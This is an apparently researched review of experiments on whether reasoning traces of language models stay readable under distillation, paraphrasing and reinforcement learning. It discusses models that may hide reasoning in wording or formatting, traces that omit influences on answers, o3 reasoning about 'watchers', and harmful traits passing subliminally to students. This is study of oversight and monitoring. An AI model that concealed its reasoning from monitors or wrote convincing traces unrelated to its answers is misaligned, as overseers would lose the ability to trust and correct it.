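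Reasoning in a single strong language worked at least as well as mixing languages, so these results don't show that mixing itself is useful. The benefit seems to come from access to a language in which the model had plenty of practice. However, a Hindi speaker must still choose between a trace they can read and a model that gets more answers right.

The researchers also examined the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into the word the model would write if it stopped there. The mix of scripts inside the network closely matched the mix in the trace, with a consistent bias toward the Latin alphabet. Forcing the model to write in Hindi may therefore make it, in effect, translate from internal representations that lean toward the Latin alphabet.

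*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports evidence that switching between English and Chinese helps models reason. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, models that could switch freely were significantly more accurate than models restricted to one language. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether each possible switch would be useful. Models guided by the classifier did better than models reasoning in one language on every dataset tested. The researchers describe mixing as a deliberate strategy and advise caution about strict language rules.

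Blocking a language switch can also lower accuracy just by putting the model in an unfamiliar context, and retraining might remove most of that loss. When DeepSeek-AI used a reward to train a model to stay in one language, accuracy fell only slightly. The loss from blocking is therefore probably larger than the loss a developer would see from training on clean traces.

### Closed models

Outside researchers know o3's odd vocabulary only from published excerpts. Jose reprints one that includes the line "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage." Unlike R1's jumbled tokens, o3's odd wording reuses a small set of words. A faulty host is also unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI runs o3 itself.

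Bronson Schoen, first author of a 2025 study of scheming that described this style, was among many people who attributed it entirely to reinforcement learning for capability. He changed his mind after gaining access to versions of o3 from before its safety training. In the examples he saw, those versions lacked the extreme repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions". They still used strange terms and gave ordinary words new meanings, so reinforcement learning may have caused some of the drift. But the repetition seems to have increased later, when OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning to the traces as part of a safety method called deliberative alignment.

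This is the most direct sign from a leading model that supervised training after reinforcement learning can make traces worse. Schoen doesn't claim that it must do so, and a handful of examples from two versions can't isolate the cause, since other parts of the training may also have changed. One plausible mechanism is that o3 or a similar model wrote the safety examples, and a filter checked only whether they followed the rules. The favourite words would then have passed through, and fine-tuning would have reinforced them along with the safe behaviour. Examples written by people, or edited to remove those words, might have had the opposite effect.

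All six Claude versions in Jose's study wrote legible traces. Jose took this as a sign that models can reason readably without losing much performance, but he noted that these models gained less from their traces than other leading models did and may have had less reinforcement learning of this kind. They may also have returned only summaries of their reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason. If any of Jose's six versions did the same, the judge graded those summaries instead of the full traces.

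Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about why Claude's reasoning traces are so clear. Schoen doubts that models write in clear, polite English by default, and thinks Anthropic's training probably put some pressure on the traces. One possible source is an error that let reward graders see the traces in some training episodes of several recent Anthropic models. These graders may have given higher scores to responses whose reasoning read well, even without instructions to do so. The model would then learn to write clearer traces, or traces that look more acceptable than the computation behind them.

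Nostalgebraist finds this explanation too convenient because it treats illegible traces as evidence that reinforcement learning causes drift and legible ones as evidence of a hidden countermeasure, so no observation could count against the theory. He also doubts that occasional exposure to a grader with no instructions about the trace would improve readability more than supervised training aimed directly at it, which made o3's traces less readable. Schoen replied that these are different kinds of pressure. Fine-tuning on examples caused repetitive loops in one model, whereas he considers it well established that rewarding traces for seeming helpful and harmless teaches models to hide things.

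nostalgebraist's rerun of R1 weakens one of Schoen's examples, since R1 writes far more clearly than Jose's paper had suggested. But the rerun doesn't explain Claude, and R1's training had included a cold start and a language reward. Anthropic could test whether letting graders see a model's reasoning traces changes how it writes by training two copies with the same rewards, showing the graders the traces of only one, and comparing the two copies' writing.

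## Experiments on what students inherit from their teachers

Readability scores for released models rarely include the student before it was trained on its teacher's outputs, so they can't show what it learned from the teacher. Controlled experiments can compare the student before and after that training, but so far they have mostly measured habits of readable reasoning, such as how often a model backtracks or how much it writes.

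### Backtracking

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The teacher, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions from US patents, and the student trained on each explanation followed by the recorded product. The researchers then counted phrases that suggest a change of mind, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively".

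| Text | Traces with at least one such phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training on the explanations | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after a round on its own correct answers | 13.6% | 0.32 |
| Student after preference training on its own answers | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 3,934 tokens per problem, which works out to about 47 of these phrases. After training, its traces averaged about 490 tokens, and only one in eight contained any of the phrases. Qwen3-8B had probably learned its original habit from a teacher too, since the Qwen team trained its smaller models by distillation. If so, training on a new teacher's text replaced a style it had learned from an earlier one.

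Self-training barely changed the new style. In the first of the two rounds, the student attempted each reaction eight times and trained on its correct attempts. Backtracking apparently made little difference to whether an attempt succeeded, so filtering for correct answers preserved the style of the first examples.

The explanations may not reflect how Kimi K3 normally reasons. It could see the recorded product while writing, so it had little need to revise its answer, and the prompt asked for a concise account of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings. Aneesh and colleagues mention both possible causes but don't separate them. They also left Kimi K3's internal reasoning out of the training data. Their result is therefore good evidence that a student copies the style of its training text, but that text was a tidy explanation written on request. The count is also rough, because it includes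 phrases like "rather than", which a chemist can use without reconsidering anything, and nobody has checked it against human judgements.

The old habit didn't disappear completely. When the researchers told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its rate of reconsidering phrases rose from 0.27 to 4.9 per 1,000 tokens. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than when they neutrally asked it to review the answer. A developer who uses clean examples to train a quirk out of a model might find that the quirk comes back under unusual prompts.

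Some of the student's faults did not come from the training text. Every training example closed the reasoning trace before giving the answer, but the student left its trace open in 16.4% of responses.

The same explanations helped a stronger model much more. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B finished its reasoning within 16,384 tokens on only 41% of the test problems. Afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. Kimi K3, which wasn't trained on this dataset, scored 57.4% on the same test. The researchers didn't measure backtracking in the larger model, but it clearly learned brevity from the explanations.

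In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher and kept the problems the same. They took three pairs of related models, each with one model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, and made teachers by averaging the two models' weights in proportions that changed in steps of a fifth. The students had between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems that every teacher from a pair had solved. As the brief model's share increased, the teachers abruptly stopped reasoning at length, and the students used words like "wait" and "recheck" less, closely matching the change in their teachers.

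Since each student started from the same weights and saw the same problems, the difference must come from the teachers' text. But the solutions also became shorter, so the students could have learned either the reflective words themselves or a long format that leaves room for them.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the habit in the students' weights. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on (an adapter), which held everything the student learned. Adapters trained on long-reasoning teachers had a part in common. Removing it cut the reflective words to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level, and the students then wrote mostly short, complete solutions. This might be a way to remove an unwanted habit without new training data, although outside one teacher pair and one other case, removing random parts of similar size often worked nearly as well. Most of the students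 also did worse on mathematics than before training, so the results may not hold for capable models.

### Which sentences come from the teacher

A student's trace mixes what it learned with what it would have written anyway. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) separate these one sentence at a time. They have a distilled model answer a question, then calculate how probable each sentence in its trace is under the teacher, the student before training, and the student after training. A sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long sentences don't score low just for being long. A sentence of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.65.

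The method attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher's score is well above the untrained student's, and to the student if it is well below. If the two scores are close but the trained student's differs from them, the sentence counts as "boosted", meaning both models could already have written it and training made it more likely.

The researchers applied this to two students of DeepSeek-R1 models and to a model trained on the LIMO dataset. On average, more than 70% of the sentences were either the teacher's or boosted. The teacher's sentences were most common near the start of the trace, during question analysis and planning. In the two R1 students, they were also more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones.

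Distillation can therefore strengthen habits that a student already had, including unhelpful ones. This might explain why the Llama model distilled from R1 mixed languages on Arabic questions far more than R1 did, but nobody has applied the method to that case.

Liu and colleagues then used their method to choose training data. When a teacher had written several responses to the same question, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. On four mathematics tests, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing a response at random.

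The same rule could make quirks more common, because it detects differences such as an odd word that the teacher uses habitually and the student would almost never write. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains one such word, with a probability of 0.5 under the teacher and one in a million under the student, and the models agree on the other 19 tokens. If the teacher's score for the sentence is 0.60, the student's is 0.31. The gap is well above the threshold of 0.1 that worked best in one of the tests, so a single odd word would be enough to mark the whole sentence as the teacher's. GRAPE, a rival method, selects the responses that are most likely under the untrained student, which should favour traces with fewer oddities. It did worse than random choice in two of the four tests and better in the other two.

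Students may also learn which of the teacher's sentences matter. A Transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one. Some parts of the network repeatedly attend to a handful of earlier sentences, often ones that plan the work or check it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student attends to the same sentences as its teacher. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, and the researchers ranked the sentences by how much attention they received from each model.

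On mathematics problems, the correlation between the student's and teacher's sentence rankings was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 afterwards. The two models shared about 2.5 of their top five sentences before distillation and 2.9 after. On general-knowledge questions, the overlap rose from about 1.9 to 2.4. The paper concludes that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement existed before training. Training on any long solutions might have raised it by a similar amount. Training a second student on a different teacher's solutions would test this.

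### Length and the order of steps

People take longer over harder problems, and R1 writes more on them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether R1's students also write more on harder problems. The title refers to two Chinese sayings, one about copying someone's walk so badly that you forget your own and one about a student who surpasses the teacher. They compared 14 models on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about cause and effect. Earlier research had recorded how long people took on these tasks.

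For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the trace length with the logarithm of human response times. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six students, and 0.53 for ordinary versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their trace lengths correlated with R1's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary versions. The students still answered more questions correctly than the ordinary versions, 90.0% against 85.7% on average.

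Hu and colleagues conclude that supervised training passes on the form of reasoning without its function, and that a match with human effort comes from reinforcement learning. Their data support the first conclusion fairly well. However, the ordinary versions are instruction-tuned models, while most of the students started from base models, so the comparison doesn't quite show each student before and after distillation.

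The second part is harder to accept. The students trained on the same 800,000 examples as Dev3, which became R1 after one more round of reinforcement learning. R1 had therefore imitated that text too. Either the last round restored R1's match with human effort, or a model much larger than the students can keep the match through supervised training. Testing Dev3 would distinguish between these explanations.

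The paper also reports a "Linear Inflation Law", under which a student multiplies the length of its usual output by about 2.44 however hard the problem is, but this can't be literally true. Multiplying every length by the same number would add a constant to its logarithm and leave the correlation with human times unchanged. That correlation was lower in the students, so they must have lengthened some answers far more than others. The 2.44 figure comes from average tokens per correct answer, which can rise steadily from model to model even if no such rule holds for individual problems.

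In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) studied the order of reasoning steps. They split each trace into paragraphs and had a language model label each paragraph by the kind of work it did, such as calculation or verification. On 150 paragraphs, the model's labels agreed closely with one researcher's. They then calculated how often each kind of step follows each other kind, and measured how far three of R1's students diverged from R1. They also compared QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning and is not one of R1's students. The table gives KL divergences, so lower numbers mean a closer match to R1.

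| Mathematics questions | Three students of R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.36 to 1.83 | 0.27 |
| High school | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.07 |
| College | 0.29 to 0.78 | 0.26 |

Matos and colleagues interpret the high-school results as successful transfer and the elementary results as failure. On elementary questions, the students used about 20% fewer tokens than R1 to check their work. The researchers suggest that the students had learned a sophisticated routine from hard problems and couldn't adapt it to easy ones.

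The high-school result is weak evidence of inheritance, however, because QwQ matched R1 just as well without having trained on R1's traces in this way. Both models may simply go through school mathematics in the usual order. The study didn't measure the Qwen and Llama models before distillation, which would have shown how much of the students' resemblance came from R1. The more interesting result is at the elementary level, where the 32-billion-parameter student diverged and QwQ did not. The two share an architecture and ran at the same reduced precision, so neither factor explains the difference.

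All three students diverged from R1 most on the elementary questions. DeepSeek-AI's training examples probably included few simple sums, so the students would have had to extrapolate R1's behavior on them. If so, a student could also have quirks on other unfamiliar questions that its teacher doesn't have, and these couldn't be predicted by inspecting the teacher's traces.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

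The habits described so far were all visible in the training text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up traits that a reader can't see there. They told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose owls 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

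The effect also occurred with reasoning traces. In one experiment, a teacher that had learned to give harmful advice wrote reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. The researchers removed traces with wrong answers and those that a judge model rated harmful or suspicious. A student trained on the remaining traces still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's traces.

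This mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes a small step of training, then a small step of training the student on the teacher's output, on any subject, moves the student in the same general direction. A student with different weights doesn't share that starting point, so there is no reason to expect the same text to push it toward the trait.

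Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and found that most of it depended on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When the researchers excluded those tokens from training, the transfer mostly stopped. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, also usually suppressed it.

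A filter that checks only the visible text therefore can't guarantee that a student won't inherit its teacher's traits. A developer could delete every trace that contains "marinade" and still, in principle, pass on some tendency to write it. The risk should be greatest where the teacher and student share a base model, as Dev2 and Dev3 did in DeepSeek-AI's pipeline, or where a model trains on its own traces, as Qwen3 did. It should be much smaller for the Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1. Kimi K3 and Qwen3-8B also come from different families, so the chemistry student almost certainly learned its style from the words in the traces.

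Hidden transfer may also be a weaker threat for writing quirks than for preferences. Training on lists of numbers gave the student no practice at naming a favourite animal, so nothing opposed the preference for owls. A student trained on filtered traces, however, practises reasoning without the quirk thousands of times. An experiment could test this by removing every visible instance of a quirk from a teacher's traces, training a student from the same base model on them, and counting how often the quirk appears in the student's reasoning.

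### Illegible traces as training data

None of these distillation experiments tested whether students inherit illegible text. The teachers wrote fluently, and the researchers measured backtracking, sentence choice, attention, length and the order of steps. The lower readability scores of some R1-distilled models don't settle the question, because of the doubts described earlier about judges and hosting companies.

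Some developers want to publish reasoning traces without letting competitors train on them, so researchers have tried to prevent distillation by damaging the traces in ways that preserve the answers. Hartman and colleagues describe two such methods. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice of tokens to make its text worse training material, and often produces ungrammatical sentences, nonsensical tokens and loops. One example includes the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". The other method, DOGe, retrains the teacher's last layer and produces text that changes subject abruptly.

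In these studies, damaging the traces succeeds if a student trained on them solves fewer problems. The examples don't show whether the student also writes garbled traces, because Hartman and colleagues caption the garbled passages as student output but describe them as the altered traces. The damage also differs from ordinary drift because it was designed to harm the student. Text that drifted under outcome rewards had to be compatible with correct answers, and a student might learn from it with little loss.

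The codebook experiment by Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, described in the first section, trained a model on traces that an outsider can't read. But the researchers invented the code and used it consistently in every example, whereas a teacher's own odd words are irregular and appear in only some of its traces.

QwQ would be a good teacher for the missing experiment, because Bernick reproduced its high illegibility scores. Researchers could sort its correct traces by whether they contain real nonsense, leaving out those that merely switch to Chinese or hesitate. They could then train copies of one student on sets with different proportions of nonsense. Given the training objective, each student should end up near the proportion in its own set, much as the chemistry student's backtracking came close to that of its corpus. This applies even to words chosen at random. A student can't learn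 which random word comes next, but it can learn where in a trace random words belong, and the loss rewards it for putting them there.

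## Experiments that rewrite traces before training on them

A developer can reword a teacher's bad traces instead of discarding them. DeepSeek-AI used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's traces for the cold start, but it didn't train a second model on the unedited text, so its results don't show whether the rewriting hurt performance. Experiments from 2025 make this comparison, though mostly with traces that people could already read.

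### Paraphrasing Claude's traces

The closest comparison is Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a 2025 experiment by Fabien Roger. It tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hides extra reasoning in the wording or formatting of its text. For instance, a model could record one result by using a bulleted list and another by using a numbered list, then use that information later in the trace, while a reader would see only an ordinary list. If the model relied on such a code, paraphrasing should break it, and a student trained on the paraphrases should do worse than one trained on the original traces.

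Roger took 10,000 correct traces on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase them in a standard format. He dropped both versions of a trace if the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed about one pair in ten. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the paraphrases and another on the originals, and tested these students on a sample of 1,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. He also trained students on several kinds of damaged or empty traces.

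| Training text | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original traces | Baseline |
| Paraphrased traces | About 1.4 points lower |
| Traces paraphrased in chunks | Slightly lower |
| Traces with 5% of words dropped at random | Slightly lower |
| Traces with 20% of words dropped at random | Much lower |
| Empty traces | More than 50 points lower |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 | No better than empty traces |

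Roger described the gap between the original and paraphrased traces as very small. He later put five times the gap at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. With a sample of 1,500, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so paraphrasing could lower accuracy by a few points or not at all.

Roger multiplied the gap by five because the paraphraser may not have broken every link in a hidden code. If it broke at least a fifth of them, the code could contribute at most five times the measured loss, or 7 points, compared with the more than 50 that the model gains from writing a trace at all. Roger acknowledged that the argument is rough, since a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points. He said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him. By the same calculation, a hidden code could then contribute 25 points.

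For the chunked version, Claude paraphrased each trace in pieces, which made the style less consistent. Anthropic's page says that this hurt small models most, but Roger later said he had based that remark on earlier results and would correct it. He also tried four weaker base models. They scored far lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but paraphrasing again made little difference.

Roger ran the word-dropping test only on one of the weaker models. If the original traces contained a fragile code, dropping random words should have damaged them more than it damaged the paraphrases, but the damage was about equal.

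These results are good evidence that rewording a clear trace reduces accuracy only slightly. They are much weaker evidence about unreadable traces, because Claude's traces were already fluent English. A paraphraser can restate "let me double-check this" without losing anything, but it would have to guess what o3's "disclaim disclaim vantage" means. Claude also had a relatively generous token budget for all of these traces, so there was little pressure to develop shorthand. Roger agreed that someone should repeat the test with tighter budgets.

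Readers of the experiment raised two other doubts. The first was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it while paraphrasing. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see results from other paraphrasers. The second was that a paraphraser could replace one code with an equivalent one, for example by turning every numbered list into a bulleted list. Roger had tried to prevent this by sampling paraphrases at a temperature of 1, so that the same wording could be paraphrased in different ways.

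### What the paraphraser added

Paraphrasing also introduced new habits, which the students learned. Anthropic published traces for two problems, one of which was to find the cosecant of 330°. The original trace reaches the correct answer, −2, and continues "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase replaces this doubt with a false statement: "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation."

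A student trained on such paraphrases made the same kind of mistake. In its attempt at this problem, it twice found the correct coordinates for the angle and both times added "This is wrong." The second time, it gave the reason that the cosine must be negative in the fourth quadrant, where it is positive. The student may have written the stock phrase first and then produced bad mathematics to justify it, but one sample isn't enough to show that.

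The paraphraser also labeled its steps with phrases such as "Doing substitution:". Labels like this appear in all four published excerpts from students but in none of the original excerpts. Three of the four student excerpts also include "Let's try something different", another of the paraphraser's phrases. One chunked paraphrase contains the sentence "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X. The X looks like a placeholder that the paraphraser didn't fill in.

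Four excerpts are too few to measure how often the students used these phrases, but they are consistent with the chemistry experiment, in which the student backtracked about as often as the explanations it had learned from. A paraphraser's habits could also be more common in the training data than the quirks it removes, because every example passes through the same paraphraser. If a teacher writes "marinade" in 5% of its traces and the paraphraser writes "Doing computation:" in 80%, the student will probably learn the paraphraser's habit much more strongly. This would still be an improvement, because "Doing computation:" is easy to read, but replacing quirks with false statements that a correct result is wrong would be worse.

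### The traces that teach best and the traces people prefer

Rewriting a trace could do more harm if it also shortens the trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared four kinds of trace as training data and asked people how easy each was to follow. The traces were for questions from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. A typical question lists a person's jobs with dates and asks who else employed them while they worked at a certain university.

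R1 wrote the first set of traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. GPT-4o-mini then summarized these traces in under 100 words and, separately, explained how R1 had reached its answers. A program produced the remaining set by filling in a two-sentence template. One sentence named the relation between the dates, and the other quoted the relevant facts.

The researchers recruited 100 people and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group rated only one kind of trace, on the same five questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. Six of the ratings covered how easy the reasoning was to predict, understand and check against the facts. Three covered mental demand, effort and frustration. The table shows the average for each set.

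| Kind of trace | Ease of following (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summaries | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanations | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Template | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The order was almost reversed for accuracy. R1's traces produced the most accurate students, except when the student was Qwen3-8B, and the template traces produced the least accurate. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that R1's traces were best for accuracy and worst for readers. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on whatever traces work best and produce explanations for users separately.

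That conclusion goes further than the ratings support. R1's traces in this study weren't garbled. In one published example, the trace goes through a politician's jobs one at a time, compares the dates and considers whether party membership counts as a position. It is long-winded, but a patient reader can follow it, and 3.4 is above the midpoint of the scale. Participants seem to have objected mainly to length, which the summaries and templates reduced by leaving out steps. A student trained on these shortened traces may do worse because it has less reasoning to learn from, rather than because the text is easier to read.

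To separate the two, researchers would need to rewrite R1's traces in clearer prose without dropping any steps, then measure both accuracy and ratings. Roger's experiment did roughly the first half of this, and accuracy barely changed, but it had no human readers. Together, the two studies suggest that cutting reasoning lowers accuracy much more than changing the wording does.

In one of the explanations, the rewriter also adds that the user "might be testing my ability to logically parse timelines". This remark has nothing to do with the person's employment history, and a student could learn to write similar ones in its own traces.

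### Putting human solutions into a model's words

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) started with human-written solutions from two datasets, MATH and MBPP (short Python programming problems). They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, paraphrase the solutions without adding details, then trained smaller models on the original or paraphrased versions. They also trained smaller models on solutions that Gemma wrote, some with correct answers and some with wrong ones. The table shows the highest percentage of test problems each smaller model solved at any point in training.

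| Student and test | Human solutions | Human solutions, paraphrased | Gemma's correct solutions | Gemma's wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

The original human solutions were the worst training data in every row, worse even than solutions that reached the wrong answer. The smallest Gemma model scored 17% on MATH after training on them, the same as it had scored without any training when given four worked examples in its prompt. Paraphrasing helped every student, and gains in all five comparisons are unlikely to be luck. The three-point gain for Gemma-2-2B is small on its own, since each score on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

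Chandra and colleagues attribute this to how close the text is to what the student would write. They measured closeness with perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing between four equally likely tokens. Paraphrasing the MATH solutions lowered perplexity by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. This seems small for a gain of seven points in the 9-billion-parameter student, so the paraphraser may also have helped in other ways, such as making the layout more consistent.

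Training data that is close to what the student would write can still lower its score. The researchers had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. At the start of training, these were about as predictable to the student as Gemma's good solutions. But a student trained only on them scored 8% on MATH, down from 12% with no training or examples. When these made up a quarter of the training solutions and the rest had correct answers, the student scored 18%.

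The text that differs most from a model's own writing is also the hardest for it to learn from, so human solutions might pull the model's wording toward ordinary prose but teach it less mathematics. Paraphrasing the solutions recovers some accuracy but replaces the human wording with the paraphraser's. This was harmless in these experiments because the paraphraser, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote clearly and the students had no known quirks. If a student already mixed languages, making the examples as predictable as possible to it could introduce the same mixing. A paraphraser without such quirks would be safer, and it need not be closely related to the student, since Gemma's paraphrases also helped the Llama and Qwen students.

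The result also covers only one kind of human writing, because the solutions in MATH are finished answers without the false starts and checks that a person thinking aloud would include. DeepSeek-AI made the same complaint about human solutions when it chose to build R1's cold start from model traces. Chandra and colleagues didn't test think-aloud reasoning from humans. They also measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the students trained on human solutions wrote more readable traces.

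### Deleting the nonsense

When a trace really is garbled, deleting the nonsense may be more realistic than paraphrasing it. Roger, the commenter who objected to Jose's truncation test, proposed this alternative, with a capable language model making the deletions.

He illustrated the problem with truncation using an invented trace that adds four numbers, with "marinade" scattered between the steps. The word contributes nothing, but cutting the trace where it first appears also removes the last two additions. Deleting only the word would leave all the arithmetic.

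Roger forecast a loss of no more than 3% for the models in Jose's study and guessed that careful editing could bring it below 1%. Jose expected a larger loss for traces like o3's. Jose had asked a Claude model to explain a garbled passage that contained part of the final answer, and the only reply was that the model was confused.

Roger could be right about every model in Jose's study and Jose right about o3, because the study didn't include o3. Jose regarded about half of the traces from R1 and QwQ as fairly legible, and R1's traces were more legible still in the later reruns. Settling the disagreement would require o3's full traces, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

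Nobody appears to have published results from the deletion test on any model. Jose planned a paraphrasing experiment but said he never got to it. QwQ is again the obvious candidate, provided that the editor leaves Chinese passages and hesitations unchanged.

A drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret without a further control. Roger found that deleting 5% of words at random does slight harm and deleting 20% does much more, even in clear traces. An editor that deleted many ordinary words by mistake would therefore lower accuracy even if the nonsense was useless. Researchers could measure this effect by training another student on traces with the same number of ordinary words removed.

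Researchers could also replace the nonsense with dots, as Biddulph suggested, to check whether the extra tokens give the model useful time to compute. In Roger's experiment, counting to 3,000 didn't help. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later published evidence that recent language models can use filler tokens, so his result may not hold for newer models.

### Readable traces that don't explain the answer

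The main objection to rewriting traces is that it could make a student's reasoning look good without making it faithful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to produce a tidy trace and a correct answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the trace.

Bhambri and colleagues show that a student model can learn to give correct answers after incorrect traces. They trained some students on template traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong facts, followed by the correct answer. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short passages, a small Qwen student trained this way never picked out the right facts in its traces, but 95.2% of its answers were correct. In an example from CoTemp QA, a Llama student had to say who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University. Its trace cited a job at a Royal Air Force college that was several years too early,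 but its answer, "History Museum of Armenia", was correct.

A reader who didn't check the dates would find that trace clear. Participants in the rating study gave the correct version of this template the highest marks for having no gaps and for agreeing with the facts. These ratings, which the researchers call faithfulness, measure how convincing a trace looks. A model can write a convincing trace that plays no part in its answer.

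However, these students didn't need a trace, since the same Qwen model got 97.9% on bAbI after training on questions and answers alone. Roger's students lost more than 50 points without a trace. Meaningless filler didn't make up the difference, so the content of their paraphrased traces must have contributed to the answers. This is the best reply to the objection, and it agrees with METR's finding that traces are most informative when a model needs them to solve the task. It also suggests that developers who train on rewritten traces can easily check whether a student relies on its trace by testing it without one. If accuracy stays the same, the trace may not be contributing to the answers.

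Even a trace that the model needs can leave out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic added hints to test questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, then checked whether the models mentioned using them. Anthropic describes some of the results as negative. Both models normally write readable traces, so a readable trace can still omit an influence on the answer. The study didn't train models on rewritten traces, so it can't show whether rewriting makes such omissions more common.

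One reader of Roger's experiment described a case that paraphrasing wouldn't fix. A model strongly inclined towards an answer might justify it with plausible reasons that aren't its real ones, and a good paraphrase would preserve that misleading argument. Roger replied that he worries more about reasoning hidden in a trace's meaning than in its formatting. He guessed that current models do little of either, but his experiment tested only for reasoning hidden in formatting.

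Rewriting could also remove information that a monitor needs. In o3's traces, "watchers" sometimes refers to the people who might be reading. An editor that knows this could make the trace more useful by replacing the word with a plain phrase, but one that doesn't could delete it as nonsense, and the student would learn to reason about being watched without mentioning it. To measure how often this happens, researchers could train one student on traces in which the teacher relies on a clue and another on cleaned versions of the same traces, then compare how often a monitor detects the clue in each student's reasoning. Roger, Bhambri and Chandra didn't run such a test. A developer could keep the original traces for inspection, but those would show only the teacher's reasoning.

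## Experiments that combine supervised data with reinforcement learning

Training on clean or rewritten traces gives a model a readable style, but most developers then apply reinforcement learning, which can change that style. In DeepSeek-AI's experiment, a small model distilled from curated traces began mixing languages again unless a reward kept it to one language. Other researchers have since applied much more reinforcement learning to similar models, and some have supplied examples during reinforcement learning as well as before it.

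### Trying to make a readable model unreadable

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training two of the Qwen models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to try to make their traces illegible. The researchers wanted to study a model that did useful reasoning in text people can't follow. They trained on mathematics problems, typically 128 per step with five attempts at each, and had Grok 4 Fast, a commercial model, rate readability from 0 to 100.

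| Setting | Values | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 to 1.5 | Usually few odd tokens at lower values, nonsense in several runs at 1.5 |
| Entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable text | 0.005 or none | On GSM8K, nonsense at temperature 1.5 with the bonus, little or none without it |
| KL coefficient | −0.1 to 0.1 | Negative values often produced strings of junk after a correct solution |
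| Length budget | 10 to 500 tokens | Shorter traces that stayed mostly legible but often did little work |

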